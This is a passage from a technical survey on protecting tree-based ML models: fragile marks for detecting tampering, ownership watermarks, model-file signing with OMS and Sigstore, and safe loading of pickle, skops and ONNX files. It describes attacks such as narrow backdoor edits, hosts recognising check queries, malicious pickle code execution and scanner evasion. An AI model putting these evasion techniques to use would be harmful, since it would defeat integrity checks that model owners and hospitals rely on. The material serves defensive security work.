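An owner who can only query a hosted model can't use any of these defences.

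### Hiding a message in the model's answers

*Integrity Authentication in Tree Models* (Zhao, Lao and Li, 2022) describes a way for an owner to check whether a model hosted by someone else has been changed. Before handing over the model, the owner adjusts a few leaves so that the predictions for certain secret inputs, called keys, encode a message. If the host later changes the model, some of these predictions should change too. The paper calls the message a signature, but it is not a digital signature and involves no private key. The owner needs only the predicted classes, so the check works even if the service hides its probabilities.

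The scheme is for boosted models with three or more classes. Such a model adds one tree per class in each training round and predicts the class whose leaf outputs have the highest total. The scheme has four steps:

1. **Find inputs near a class boundary.** A program picks one leaf at random from each tree, making sure that at least one input can reach them all. It constructs such an input and measures the gap between the two highest class totals. After many attempts, it keeps the inputs with the smallest gaps. Finding the best possible set is NP-hard, but the scheme only needs gaps that are small enough.
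2. **Select keys that don't interfere with each other.** Each key must have a leaf of its own, which no other key reaches, in a tree for one of its two leading classes.
3. **Encode the message.** Each key carries one bit. For a 1, the program adjusts the key's own leaf just enough for the second-placed class to win. For a 0, it changes nothing.
4. **Query the hosted model later.** The owner sends the keys and compares the predicted classes with the stored message.

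Suppose a key's totals are 2.10 for class A, 2.08 for class B and −1.50 for class C, so the model predicts A by a margin of 0.02. To encode a 1, the program adds 0.02001 to the key's own leaf in a class B tree. This raises B's total to 2.10001 and changes the prediction to B. If the host then adds a class A tree that outputs 0.001 for the key, the prediction returns to A and the owner notices.

Twenty keys allow 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, different messages, so the owner can give each customer a version with its own message. The search needs no training data, so a trusted third party could add the message without seeing any patient records.

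### Accuracy and the two tampering tests

Zhao and colleagues tried the scheme on 20 public datasets with 15 model sizes each. Starting from 40 candidates, they found at least 20 usable keys in 292 of the 300 cases. The worst case, a model with few small trees, had nine keys, enough for 512 messages. With 50 rounds of 20-leaf trees, the search took less than 22 seconds on every dataset.

The researchers changed the answers to 20 keys in each of 60 models to measure the effect on ordinary predictions. In 35 of these models, no prediction on the test set changed. The paper gives 0.08% as the largest share of changed predictions, but its detailed counts include 9 of 6,621 (0.14%) and 1 of 462 (0.22%). Even these shares are very small, and the loss of accuracy can be no larger and may be smaller, since some of the changed predictions may have been wrong before.

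They then tampered with models for five of the datasets. In one test, they continued training for 1, 5 or 10 rounds, which added trees. In the other, they removed the last 1, 5 or 10 rounds. The table shows the share of key answers that changed.

| Tampering | Cases | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding trees | 45 | 25% | 49% | 70% |
| Removing trees | 45 | 35% | 55% | 75% |

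The paper summarises both results as more than 30%, although a few results for added trees were 30% or less. The difference hardly matters for detection, because one wrong answer is enough to show that the model has changed. The check succeeded in all 90 cases.

The averages are close to half, probably because an altered key's new class wins by only about 0.00001. Almost any change to the totals is larger than that, and about half of such changes would favour the old class. Keys that encode a 0 keep their original, wider gaps, so they should be less sensitive. Zhao and colleagues suggest always altering some of the keys and using the rest to make each customer's message unique.

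### Edits that avoid every key

Adding or removing whole trees is relatively easy to detect because every tree gives an output for every input, so these changes can affect all the keys. The experiments did not include edits to a single leaf or threshold, or backdoor rules like those of Huang and colleagues.

If an edit changes each key's answer independently with probability *q*, the edit goes undetected with all *S* keys with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>*S*</sup>. This calculation is not from the paper.

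| *q* | Chance that 20 keys miss the edit | Chance that 40 keys miss the edit | Keys needed to detect 99% of such edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.0008 | 0.0000006 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 4,603 |

A check with forty keys would almost certainly detect an edit that changes 30% of key answers, but it would miss an edit that changes 1% of them about two-thirds of the time.

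An edit to one leaf can change the answer only for keys that reach that leaf, so real edits don't affect keys independently. If no key reaches the edited leaf, repeating the check with the same keys won't detect the edit. If 20 keys were equally likely to land in any of a tree's 20 leaves, a given leaf would contain no key 36% of the time. With 40 keys, this falls to 13%. An attacker can affect an even smaller region by splitting a leaf with another test.

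The example tree shows how this can happen. With a cut-off of 0.5, an owner might check three people next to the thresholds:

| Person checked | Correct answer | Answer if the age threshold moves to 80 | Answer if people aged 70 to 72 always get "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 59, BMI 28.9 | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| Age 60, BMI 28.9 | Positive | **Negative** | Positive |
| Age 60, BMI 29 | Negative | Negative | Negative |

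The second person's prediction reveals the moved threshold. But nobody in the table is aged 70 to 72, so the check misses the other edit, which gives a 71-year-old with a BMI of 25 the wrong result.

Backdoors are usually narrow in this sense. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes backdoored models that generally perform like the original but behave differently on a sparse set of inputs. An owner can improve the odds of detecting a backdoor by adding keys in regions where a wrong answer would do the most harm. The owner doesn't have to alter any leaves for these extra keys, because recording the original model's answers is enough.

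The owner can check the deployed model completely if the service returns optimal counterfactuals. The method of Khouna and colleagues uses these to make an exact copy of the model's decisions, which the owner can compare with the original. This would reveal any changed decision, however few inputs it affects, provided the host answers all the owner's queries with the same model it uses for customers.

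### Dishonest hosts and legitimate changes

A dishonest host can keep the original model and use it to answer only the owner's check queries, but it has to recognise them first. In tests on image classifiers, Hoque, Riya and colleagues (*The Fingerprinting Paradox*, 2026) found that the sensitivity that makes such queries useful for detecting tampering can also make them easier to recognise.

The host of a tree model may also be able to recognize the keys. Zhao and colleagues' scheme searches for keys without using real records, so a key could describe an implausible person, such as a five-year-old with a mortgage. The model also scores two classes almost equally on the altered keys, which is probably rare for ordinary queries. The owner can mix keys with normal traffic, send them from accounts that the host doesn't link to the owner, and save some for later checks. These precautions make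 recognition harder but can't rule it out.

An honest host can also cause a false alarm. If it converts the leaf outputs to 16-bit numbers to save memory, an output near 0.1 can be off by about 0.00003, which is three times the margin that keeps an altered key in its new class. The owner should therefore add the message after any conversion and test the keys on the software that the host will use.

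Updates can also cause false alarms. In 2022, Zhao and colleagues described retraining only some of a boosted model's trees as an open problem. Lin, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree*, have since developed a way to add or delete training records by updating the existing trees, without changing their number. A hospital might use it to remove a patient who has withdrawn consent. The removal could change some key answers even though the hospital approved it, so the owner would have to prepare new keys after each update. An update that affected only a few leaves could also leave every key answer unchanged. Neither paper tests how often the keys would detect such updates.

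### Ownership watermarks

The scheme of Zhao and colleagues is a fragile mark, which is meant to break when someone edits the model. An ownership watermark should instead survive edits, so that the owner can still recognise a stolen copy. A fragile mark is unsuitable for this because a thief could damage it by adding a single round of trees.

In 2025, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues proposed an ownership watermark for random forests trained without bagging (*Watermarking Decision Tree Ensembles*). The owner chooses a secret string of bits, one for each tree, and a small set of training records. Each tree must classify all of these records correctly if its bit is 0 and misclassify all of them if its bit is 1. To prove ownership, the owner gives the bits and the records to a legal authority, which queries the suspected copy and checks each tree's votes against its bit. On three datasets,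 the watermark reduced accuracy by at most about two percentage points.

The method requires the votes of individual trees, which a thief has no reason to provide. It also requires the owner to disclose some real training records (about 2% in the recommended setting), which would be hard to justify for medical data. The owner mixes these records with other test data, but whoever runs the suspected copy still receives them.

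Calzavara and colleagues assume the thief does not modify the forest and leave modified copies to future work, so their experiments don't show whether the watermark survives edits.

*Robust Watermarking on Gradient Boosting Decision Trees* (Chung, Lao and Zhao, 2025) tests whether a watermark survives further training. The method assigns wrong labels to selected records and retrains parts of the existing trees until the model reproduces those labels. It doesn't add trees, because a thief could easily remove them. The team then trained the marked models further on new data and counted how many of the wrong labels the models still predicted.

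In one set of tests, the marked records came from separate data and numbered 1% of the training set. When the team marked records the model had classified correctly but with little confidence, 97–100% of the marks survived on average. When they marked outliers, about 85% survived on average, but only 35–43% did on a dataset of handwritten letters. These tests covered ordinary further training, so they don't show how well the watermark would resist someone trying to remove it.

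### Comparison with a file hash

| | Fragile mark | Ownership watermark | File hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Detect changes to a hosted model | Identify a stolen copy | Detect changes to a file |
| Access needed | Predicted classes | Predicted classes, and sometimes each tree's vote | The file itself |
| Effect of an edit | Some key answers should change | The mark should remain | The hash changes |
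| Effect on the model | A few leaf outputs change | Some deliberate errors | None |
| Main weakness | Narrow edits and hosts that recognise the keys | Deliberate removal | Doesn't show which file a remote host is running |

If the owner can read the model file, a hash detects edits much better than a fragile mark. It reveals even the narrowest backdoor, as well as edits to node counts that no query could detect. But the owner can't rely on a hash reported by the host, because a dishonest host can send the original file's hash while running an edited model. The owner or a trusted auditor has to compute the hash on the machine that serves the predictions and confirm that the machine loads that file. If the host refuses this access, the owner can only query the model, which may miss a narrow edit.

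## Signing a model file and verifying the signature

A hospital that runs its own model can check the file against a hash in a protected deployment record. If it shares the model with 20 other hospitals, each of them needs the correct hash of every new version, delivered in a way an intruder can't tamper with. With a digital signature, the other hospitals need to obtain the signer's public key only once to check every later version.

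OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a signature format for models, with a free tool for creating and checking signatures. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of the tool in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). The tool accepts any directory of files, so it works for a random forest as well as for a language model.

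### Hashes, keyed codes and signatures

| What the recipient checks | What the recipient needs | Can someone who controls the model's storage forge it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hash stored beside the model | Nothing else | Yes |
| Hash kept elsewhere | Access to that other place, for every version | Only by breaking into the other place too |
| Keyed code stored beside the model | The secret key | No, but every recipient can |
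| Digital signature stored beside the model | The signer's public key or identity | No |

A hash beside the model can still detect accidental damage, such as an interrupted download.

A program computes a message authentication code (MAC) from the file and a secret key, so an intruder without the key can't produce the code for an altered model. However, recipients need the same key to check the code. If 20 hospitals receive the model, an intruder who steals the key from one can forge a model that the other 19 will accept. MACs are therefore best suited to a single organisation that both stores and loads the model.

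### From a directory to a signature

Suppose the hospital saves the boosted version of the 15-record example tree in a directory with four files. `model.json` contains the tree, `columns.json` gives the order of the features, `settings.json` contains the cut-off of 0.5 and the version number, and `README.md` describes the model. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the tool's documentation, signing works as follows:

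1. The tool computes a hash of each file.
2. It lists the four file paths and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest.
4. It writes the manifest, the signature and any certificate into a single file, `model.sig`, which the hospital publishes with the model.

The four original files stay unchanged. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends one signed manifest rather than a separate signature for each file. Recipients then have only one signature to check, and nobody can mix files from different versions unnoticed.

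The signature protects only the files in the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack on releases whose makers signed some files, such as the model weights, but left others open to change. Signing and checking the whole release prevents it. Suppose the hospital in the example signed only `model.json`, and an intruder swapped "age" and "BMI" in `columns.json`. For a 66-year-old with a BMI of 25, the software would read the age as 25. The prediction would fall from 0.57 to 0.41, changing the result from positive to negative although the tree is intact.

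Signing takes little time. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, hashed and signed a 14 GB language model in 1.4 seconds on a server with 128 virtual processors. Verification took about 6 milliseconds on top of the hashing. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, found that hashing 140 GB during the download added less than 0.1% to the download time, while a separate pass afterwards added 53%. A forest of a few hundred megabytes is small enough that either method would do.

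### Changing a threshold from 60 to 16

A recipient's software verifies the model before loading it:

1. Check the signature on the manifest.
2. Check that the signer is the expected one. The tool has no default signer, so the recipient has to specify one.
3. Recompute the hash of every file.
4. Compare the results with the manifest, and reject the model if a hash differs or a file is missing or extra.

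Suppose an intruder changes the example tree's age threshold from 60 to 16. People aged 16 to 59 now go to the BMI test, and those with a BMI below 29 get a prediction of 0.57 instead of 0.41, so their result changes from negative to positive. The table shows the result of verification after this edit and other attacks.

| What the intruder does | Signature on the manifest | Signer | Files compared with the manifest |
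|---|---|---|---|
| Changes 60 to 16 in `model.json` | Valid | Expected | **Hash differs** |
| Also writes the new hash into the manifest | **Invalid** | – | Match |
| Also signs the new manifest as themselves | Valid | **Unexpected** | Match |
| Adds a fifth file | Valid | Expected | **Extra file** |
| Deletes `model.sig` | **Missing** | – | – |
| Restores an old version with its own signature | Valid | Expected | Match |

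Verification detects every attack except the last. It also requires access to the files, so an owner who can only query a hosted model has to use test inputs instead.

Software must treat a missing signature as a failure, because anyone who can replace the model can also delete `model.sig`. Kliukovkin recommends that a serving system refuse to start after any verification error, even if the verification program has crashed. An intruder could use this rule to keep the service offline, but Kliukovkin considers that risk acceptable. A setting that logs a warning and loads the model anyway gives no protection.

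Extra files can be dangerous if the loading program picks up whatever it finds, such as the newest `.json` file in the directory. Since version 1.1.0, the OMS tool has had an option to ignore unsigned files. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, a guide to checking OMS signatures on files for AI agents, recommends strict verification in production unless there is a documented reason to allow extra files.

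The verification software can have faults too. According to Sigstore's release notes (*Releases*), version 1.0.1 fixed a bug that made the command-line tool report success even when verification had failed. An automated pipeline that relied on this result would have loaded the tree with the threshold of 16. Teams can find such faults by altering a test copy of the model and checking whether their own system rejects it.

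### Signing with a managed key

With a managed key, the hospital creates a key pair, keeps the private key secret and gives recipients the public one. If the private key is stored in an ordinary file, an intruder can copy it and use it anywhere. A hardware token, which OMS has supported since October 2025, signs without revealing the key. An intruder who controls the connected computer could still use the token to sign a malicious model, so the token is best used through a signing service that accepts only approved models.

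Recipients also need to be sure they have the right public key. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* instructs users to download the company's certificate, which contains its public key, from the same catalogue service that supplies the models. An attacker who took over that service could provide a forged model with a matching signature and certificate. Recipients can avoid this by getting the certificate once, confirming it through another channel and keeping it for later checks.

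A thief with the private key can sign anything, and verification will succeed. The hospital then has to revoke the key, which means telling every recipient to stop accepting it. A plain signature has no trustworthy date, so the thief could pass off a new forgery as a model signed before the theft. Recipients so have to reject everything signed with the stolen key, and the hospital has to re-sign its genuine models with a new key.

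Certificates make it easier to replace a signing key. Recipients trust a root certificate, and the hospital uses that certificate's private key, which it rarely needs, to approve each new signing key. But recipients still have to learn that the old signing key is no longer valid.

### Signing with an identity and a public log

Sigstore, another OpenSSF project, avoids long-lived signing keys. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe the process:

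1. The signer's software creates a temporary key pair.
2. The signer logs in through an identity provider, such as Google or Microsoft.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that links the temporary public key to the signer's identity. It is typically valid for 10 minutes.
4. The software signs the manifest and sends the signature and certificate to a public log that accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones.
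5. The log returns a proof that it contains the entry, and the software adds this proof to the bundle.

The signer no longer needs the private key after this, so they do not have to store it. Recipients can verify the signature years later because the log's timestamp shows that the file was signed while the certificate was valid.

Recipients specify the signer's identity and the identity provider. The identity can belong to an automated job, such as a particular workflow on GitHub. If the other hospitals accept only signatures from the approved release job, a model signed from a staff member's stolen email account will fail the check.

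| | Managed key | Sigstore |
|---|---|---|
| What the signer has to protect | The private key | The login account or automated job |
| What the recipient needs | The genuine public key or root certificate | The expected identity and provider, and Sigstore's own public keys |
| Who else could enable a forgery | A certificate authority, if the signer uses one | The identity provider or Sigstore's certificate authority |
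| How the owner can discover misuse | Often only when a forged model appears | By finding an unexpected entry in the log |
| What to do after a theft | Revoke the key and sign good versions again | Secure the account and reject signatures logged during the break-in |

Sigstore's certificate authority accepts a valid login token as sufficient proof of identity, according to Sigstore's *Security Model*. Someone who takes over the hospital's account can therefore get a genuine certificate, and the log will record the forged signature like any other. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) warns that a log entry is not trustworthy in itself. The log is useful because the hospital can watch it for its own name and warn recipients about signatures it did not make, though recipients remain exposed until they get the warning. Sigstore's *Threat Model*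 recommends such monitoring, along with two-factor login for every account that signs.

The public log also reveals who signed something and when. An organisation that wants to keep this private can run its own Sigstore system, but then it must maintain and secure the certificate authority and log.

It's less clear how well Sigstore suits hospital servers without internet access. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe verification as entirely offline, while Kliukovkin recommends managed keys for isolated systems because Sigstore verification needs public infrastructure. They probably differ because the bundle contains the proof from the log, but recipients still have to obtain and update Sigstore's public keys.

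In OpenSSF's July 2026 interview *Signing the Future*, project lead Mihai Maruseac recommends Sigstore because signers don't have to worry about leaked keys. For a hospital that sends one model to a few partners, a hardware token may be simpler, as long as the hospital can quickly reach every partner if someone steals the token.

### Who signs models and who checks them

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs its Granite language models with Sigstore through its own identity provider. However, IBM's instructions, written for the October 2025 version of the tool, still describe the feature as experimental.

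OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for Kaggle, a site for sharing models and datasets, that signs each model during upload and shows whether the signature is valid. Users do no extra work, but the signature can't reveal changes made between training and upload. Kaggle would also become the identity provider, so someone who took over its login system could sign as any user.

Signing was rare before these projects. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face used the platform's older signing feature.

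CoSAI's guidance, approved on 29 September 2025, recommends the OMS format. It advises makers to sign a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication, and to add another signature when they publish it. It also advises model hubs to check uploads, and recipients to check the model after downloading it and again just before loading it.

The OMS specification has been separate from the tool since June 2025, when Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. Developers can therefore write compatible software in other programming languages. In July 2026, Maruseac expected version 1.2 of the tool to be released soon and described plans for version 2.

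Automatic signature checking is less developed than signing. Maruseac described verification by machine-learning frameworks such as PyTorch as a future possibility, and the loading functions of scikit-learn, XGBoost and LightGBM don't appear to check signatures either. KServe, a platform that can serve tree-based models, normally downloads them from cloud storage without verifying them. Kliukovkin's proposal to add hash and signature checks was still under review in July 2026. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes an add-on that stops a program from starting if its model fails verification, but the add-on was an early test version and covered only programs that the team had labelled for checking.

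A hospital that downloads a signed forest and loads it in the usual way gets no protection from the signature. The hospital has to add the verification step to its own loading script.

### Old versions with valid signatures

Suppose version 3 of the hospital's model sends patients with a missing BMI to the wrong leaf, and version 4 corrects this. An intruder can restore the whole version 3 directory, including its `model.sig`, and pass every check in the verification procedure. They could also substitute a different model from the same signer, such as one that predicts diabetes instead of strokes.

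Kliukovkin's proposal addresses this by requiring not only the expected signer but also the expected model name and, where available, the version. When Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues introduced the format, support for custom fields in the signature was still planned. The hospital can put the name and version in `settings.json`, which the manifest already covers, and the serving process can compare them with the deployment record. A pinned hash also prevents the swap.

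Recipients without a deployment record can store the highest version they have accepted and refuse anything lower. If the hospital needs to return to the trees from version 3, it can release them again as version 5.

This rule does not help a recipient who never hears about version 4 because an intruder blocks the update. One remedy is a signed notice that names the current version and expires after a week, so recipients raise an alarm if no new notice arrives. Kliukovkin lists protection against outdated versions as an open question for KServe.

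### Converted models

Converting a forest to ONNX or removing its node counts creates a new file with a different hash, so the original signature no longer applies. Whoever made the new file can sign it, but that signature proves only who made it, not that the thresholds are unchanged.

Liu and Tsai (2026) studied this problem for compressed language models in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*. They propose that someone else repeat the conversion and compare hashes, which requires a full record of how the first person did it. None of the 198 popular collections they examined recorded the software environment. For four collections that disclosed their other inputs, those inputs alone reproduced none of the main compressed files. After they supplied two missing settings, seven of eight files matched exactly on one common type of processor.

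Exporting a tree model should be easier to repeat because it mostly copies numbers, although a different library version could write them differently. The hospital can record the converter's version and settings and let an auditor repeat the export on the hospital's systems. The auditor can then sign a statement that the reduced file came from the approved model, so the hospital doesn't have to give outsiders the full model.

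### Badly trained models and private data

A signature does not show that a model is good. Meiklejohn and colleagues mention reports from October 2024 that ByteDance had fired an intern for interfering with a training process. If a company signs a sabotaged model after training, the signature protects the sabotaged version from later changes. Recipients still need test results, and CoSAI suggests signing those too, so that recipients know who vouched for them.

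CoSAI also recommends signed provenance records, which describe the data and process used to produce a model. If the hospital discovers that a dataset contains wrong diagnoses, it can use these records to find every forest trained on that dataset. The records can be false, but the signature shows who is responsible for them, so recipients can stop trusting that signer.

The current format allows only one statement per signature file, so a model with a long history could need dozens of files. Version 2 is meant to combine them. Maruseac said one proposed layout puts each statement on its own line, which would let someone delete a line unnoticed. A recipient could guard against this by requiring certain statements, such as an approved privacy check, before accepting a model.

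Signing doesn't protect the training data either. If a forest contains node counts, an attacker can even use a valid signature to confirm that the counts are genuine.

Provenance records can themselves leak information if they include the hash of the full model. If the example tree's reduced file contains class proportions and the attacker knows there were 15 training records, only 18 combinations of class counts are possible. An attacker who can reproduce the rest of the full file could build all 18 versions, hash each one and see which matches the published hash. A large forest would usually have far too many combinations to try, but the hospital can rule out this attack by keeping the full model's hash private or publishing a keyed code instead.

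## Loading a model file without running hidden code

Even a correctly signed model file may be dangerous to open, depending on its format and on the program that loads it.

### Why opening a pickle file can run code

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding a Python object, and Python carries them out in order when it loads the file. Some instructions create a number or a list. Others import a function from an installed library and call it with values from the file. A random forest needs such calls to rebuild its trees, but an attacker can add a call that deletes files or steals passwords.

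The model is complete only after Python has run the last instruction in the file, so a script that loads the file and then checks whether it contains a random forest does the check too late. Files made with joblib or cloudpickle, another Python tool for saving objects, carry the same risk because they use the same instructions. The loading program has to verify the signature on the raw bytes before Python interprets any of them.

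Pickle files remain common. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle-based models in 9.3% of them. According to *PickleBall* (2025), users download repositories with such models more than 2.1 billion times a month.

A restricted loader reads a pickle file but blocks any function that is not on an approved list. The neural-network library PyTorch has one, which blocks 15% of the pickle repositories on Hugging Face. PyTorch's loader accepts little beyond arrays of numbers, so it can't restore a scikit-learn forest. PickleBall builds a separate list for each library, but Qin and colleagues note that it still rejected 51 of 252 harmless models.

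### How skops decides what to load

skops avoids pickle altogether. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, describe a skops file as a zip archive with a JSON description of the model's parts. The loader compares the types of object and function in this description with a built-in list of trusted types. If it finds any others, it refuses the file unless the user has approved them.

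In an example from skops's documentation, a scikit-learn search over XGBoost settings needs approval for a scoring function and two XGBoost classes. A plain scikit-learn forest should need few approvals or none, so an unexpected name in its list of types to approve is a reason to stop before loading the file. skops does not audit other libraries, so approving an XGBoost type means trusting XGBoost's code.

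The example code requests the list of untrusted types and passes the whole list back as approved. The instruction to review the list first appears only in the surrounding text, so anyone who copies just the code approves whatever the file contains. Writing a fixed list of approved types into the loading script is safer. If a new file needs another type, loading fails and someone has to investigate.

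skops can also convert pickle files, but the conversion loads the pickle file first. Converting a suspicious file therefore runs any code hidden in it.

### Four flaws in skops

The security company HiddenLayer reported a flaw in skops in 2024, and public databases list three more from 2025. The CVE numbers in the table are public identifiers for security flaws.

| Published | Affected versions | Cause | Fix |
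|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 0.6 and newer | A file could load any Python function and call it, if the user trusted every type | HiddenLayer listed no fixed version; skops 0.10 removed the option to trust everything |
| July 2025 (CVE-2025-54412) | Before 0.12.0 | The type that the user approved could differ from the function that ran | 0.12.0 |
| July 2025 (CVE-2025-54413) | Before 0.12.0 | A file could reach parts of an object that it should not have been able to use | 0.12.0 |
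| August 2025 (CVE-2025-54886) | 0.12.0 and earlier | A tool for documenting models switched to joblib if the file was not a zip archive | 0.13.0 |

The 2024 attack worked if the user approved the whole list without reading it, though a careful user could have noticed an unfamiliar function in it. However, HiddenLayer's *Model Deserialization Leads to Code Execution* (2024) also found that some of skops's tools, including the command for updating old files, trusted everything automatically, so their users had no chance to review the list.

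Careful review was not enough in 2025 either. GitLab's *CVE-2025-54412* (2025) explains that a file could show the user a harmless-looking type while running a different function. GitLab's *CVE-2025-54413* (2025) calls the related flaw more severe because it depended less on which types the user trusted. According to SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-54412*, skops 0.12 ensures that the function it checks is the one it runs.

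The August flaw let an attacker bypass the check completely by supplying a joblib file. GitLab's *CVE-2025-54886* (2025) and Debian's *CVE-2025-54886* both note that the documentation tool switched to joblib without warning. Users therefore need version 0.13.0 or later as well as a reviewed list of types.

Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in skops and the neural-network library Keras, each of which let a model file run code. Both libraries describe models in JSON, so storing a model as data does not by itself make loading it safe. In a survey, the researchers also found that terms such as "safe mode" strongly influenced how secure practitioners believed a tool to be.

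### Formats that store only data

scikit-learn's guide ranks ONNX as the most secure option, followed by skops, with pickle, joblib and cloudpickle last. An ONNX model can use only a limited set of predefined operations. These can still add up to an enormous computation, so the guide recommends running ONNX models in a sandbox, an isolated environment that can limit memory and processor time.

The ranking covers scikit-learn models and leaves out the formats of XGBoost and LightGBM, which also store data rather than Python code.

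| Format | Can a file run code by design? | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| ONNX | No | Flaws in the software that reads it; excessive computation |
| XGBoost JSON or UBJSON | No | Malformed values that the library does not check |
| LightGBM text | No | Malformed values; tools that add a pickle file |
| skops | Only through approved types | Careless approval; flaws in the type check |
| pickle, joblib, cloudpickle | Yes | Any code the file's maker chose |

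The libraries that read these formats use C++, where an out-of-range array index can make a program read or overwrite unrelated memory. This may crash the program, leak data or, in the worst case, let an attacker run their own code.

XGBoost's *Security disclosure* acknowledges that an altered leaf position or a false length in a UBJSON file can cause such reads. The project considers it impractical to check every possible fault in a model file. It expects a crash rather than a security breach for most users and recommends testing models in isolation first.

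ONNX Runtime, a program that makes predictions from ONNX files, had similar gaps. In 2026, its *Add missing attribute array validation for TreeEnsembleClassifier* extended 15 checks on array sizes from regression trees to classification trees. Its *add more ORT_ENFORCE when building the tree structure of TreeEnsemble operators* added limits on feature and output numbers, because the old code relied on someone having already validated the model.

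The ONNX package doesn't validate a model when it loads one. ONNX (2026) tells users to call the checker themselves and warns that the checker may still accept a model that breaks the specification.

LightGBM had a serious flaw in 2024, in its distributed training code rather than its model files. Microsoft's *LightGBM Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2024) describes a memory error in versions before 4.6.0 that could let an attacker run code, with a severity score of 8.1 out of 10. Aikido's *lightgbm is vulnerable to Remote Code Execution (RCE)* (2025) and Snyk's *lightgbm@2.1.0 vulnerabilities* place the error in the code that connects the machines when training starts. To exploit the error, an attacker had to connect before the expected machine did. A server that only loads a finished model and makes predictions would not normally run this code.

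The text loader may have a separate weakness. *LightGBM Model File Parser*, an unofficial report, describes four altered files with invalid child or feature numbers that made LightGBM read outside its arrays during prediction. The report wrongly links this to the 2024 flaw, so structural checks are still worthwhile after upgrading to 4.6.0.

A management tool can also reintroduce pickle. HiddenLayer's *Cloudpickle Load on LightGBM SciKit Learn Model Leading to Code Execution* (2024) reports that MLflow, a platform for storing and deploying models, read ordinary LightGBM models from their text format but used cloudpickle for those with a scikit-learn interface. Teams therefore need to check which function their platform calls, as well as which format they chose.

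### What scanners detect and miss

A scanner examines a pickle file without loading it. Most scanners look for the names of functions that an attacker might use, but harmless models use some of the same functions. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) instead trains a random forest to recognise malicious files from the proportion of each type of instruction they contain.

They tested the scanners on 727 files from Hugging Face, 79 of them malicious, and on the files from the PickleBall study. The table gives results for SafePickle's random forest, trained on the first collection.

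| Scanner | Malicious files detected, Hugging Face | Harmless files flagged, Hugging Face | Malicious files detected, PickleBall | Harmless files flagged, PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 97% | 100% | 97% | 7% |
| ModelScan | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fickling | 57% | 14% | 88% | 43% |
| ClamAV | 4% | 0.2% | 27% | 1% |
| SafePickle | 88% | 3% | 93% | 39% |

SafePickle did well on files similar to its training data, but on the PickleBall files it flagged 39% of harmless models, far more than PickleScan did. Its 88% detection rate appears to be based on only 16 malicious test files.

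The paper reports an F1-score of 90% for SafePickle and at most 63% for the other scanners on the first collection, but these scores don't seem comparable. The 90% matches an average of SafePickle's separate scores for malicious and harmless files, while the published scores for PickleScan and ClamAV match their scores for malicious files alone. On malicious files alone, SafePickle would score about 82%.

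One malicious joblib file from Hugging Face imported the functions of a typical scikit-learn model but ran an operating-system command when loaded. ClamAV marked the file as suspicious, but Hugging Face's other scanners labelled it safe. SafePickle detected this file and four other real malicious files. It also detected nine files built to evade scanners, some of which hid pickle data inside compressed archives.

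An attacker might evade SafePickle by adding harmless instructions until the proportions look normal. Ohayon and colleagues leave testing this to future work.

DITTO, a scanner by Qin and colleagues, follows a file's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, then analyses how the file would use each function. In a test on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, it detected every malicious model and falsely flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. The test included a newly discovered attack in which a file refers to a function by a number instead of its name. PickleScan flagged every example of this attack, ModelScan missed them all, and Fickling could not scan them.

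Because malicious files are rare, even a scanner with a low false-alarm rate can flag more harmless files than malicious ones. If 10 of 10,000 files were malicious, a scanner that performed as DITTO did would flag those 10 and about 70 harmless ones. Missing a malicious file is more dangerous, since one is enough for an attack. A scan is therefore a useful extra check on a pickle file from an outside source, but a clean result is not a good reason to load the file on an important machine.

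### A loading sequence

A hospital can combine these precautions each time its prediction service starts:

1. **Fetch the model.** Download the exact approved version into a new folder that no other account can write to, with a limit on file size.
2. **Verify it.** Run the full signature check, including the model's name and version.
3. **Load the same bytes.** Use a loader for one named format, with a fixed list of approved types if the format is skops. If loading fails, do not try another format.
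4. **Check the structure.** Reject trees with invalid pointers, features, thresholds or outputs.
5. **Compare predictions.** Run stored test inputs and compare the results with the approved answers.
6. **Serve with few privileges.** Apply the storage limits for serving processes, and block any outgoing network connections that the service does not need.

Loading and testing should run in a separate process without access to the network or passwords, because these steps could trigger a flaw in the loader. That process also needs limits on time and memory, because ONNX's security work does not cover excessive resource use.

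A team can check the structure of a JSON or text model file before the C++ library reads it. For XGBoost, a short script can read the numbers with an ordinary JSON parser, check them and pass the same bytes to the library. This requires saving the model under a filename that ends in `.json`, because XGBoost has used the binary UBJSON format by default since version 2.1.0.

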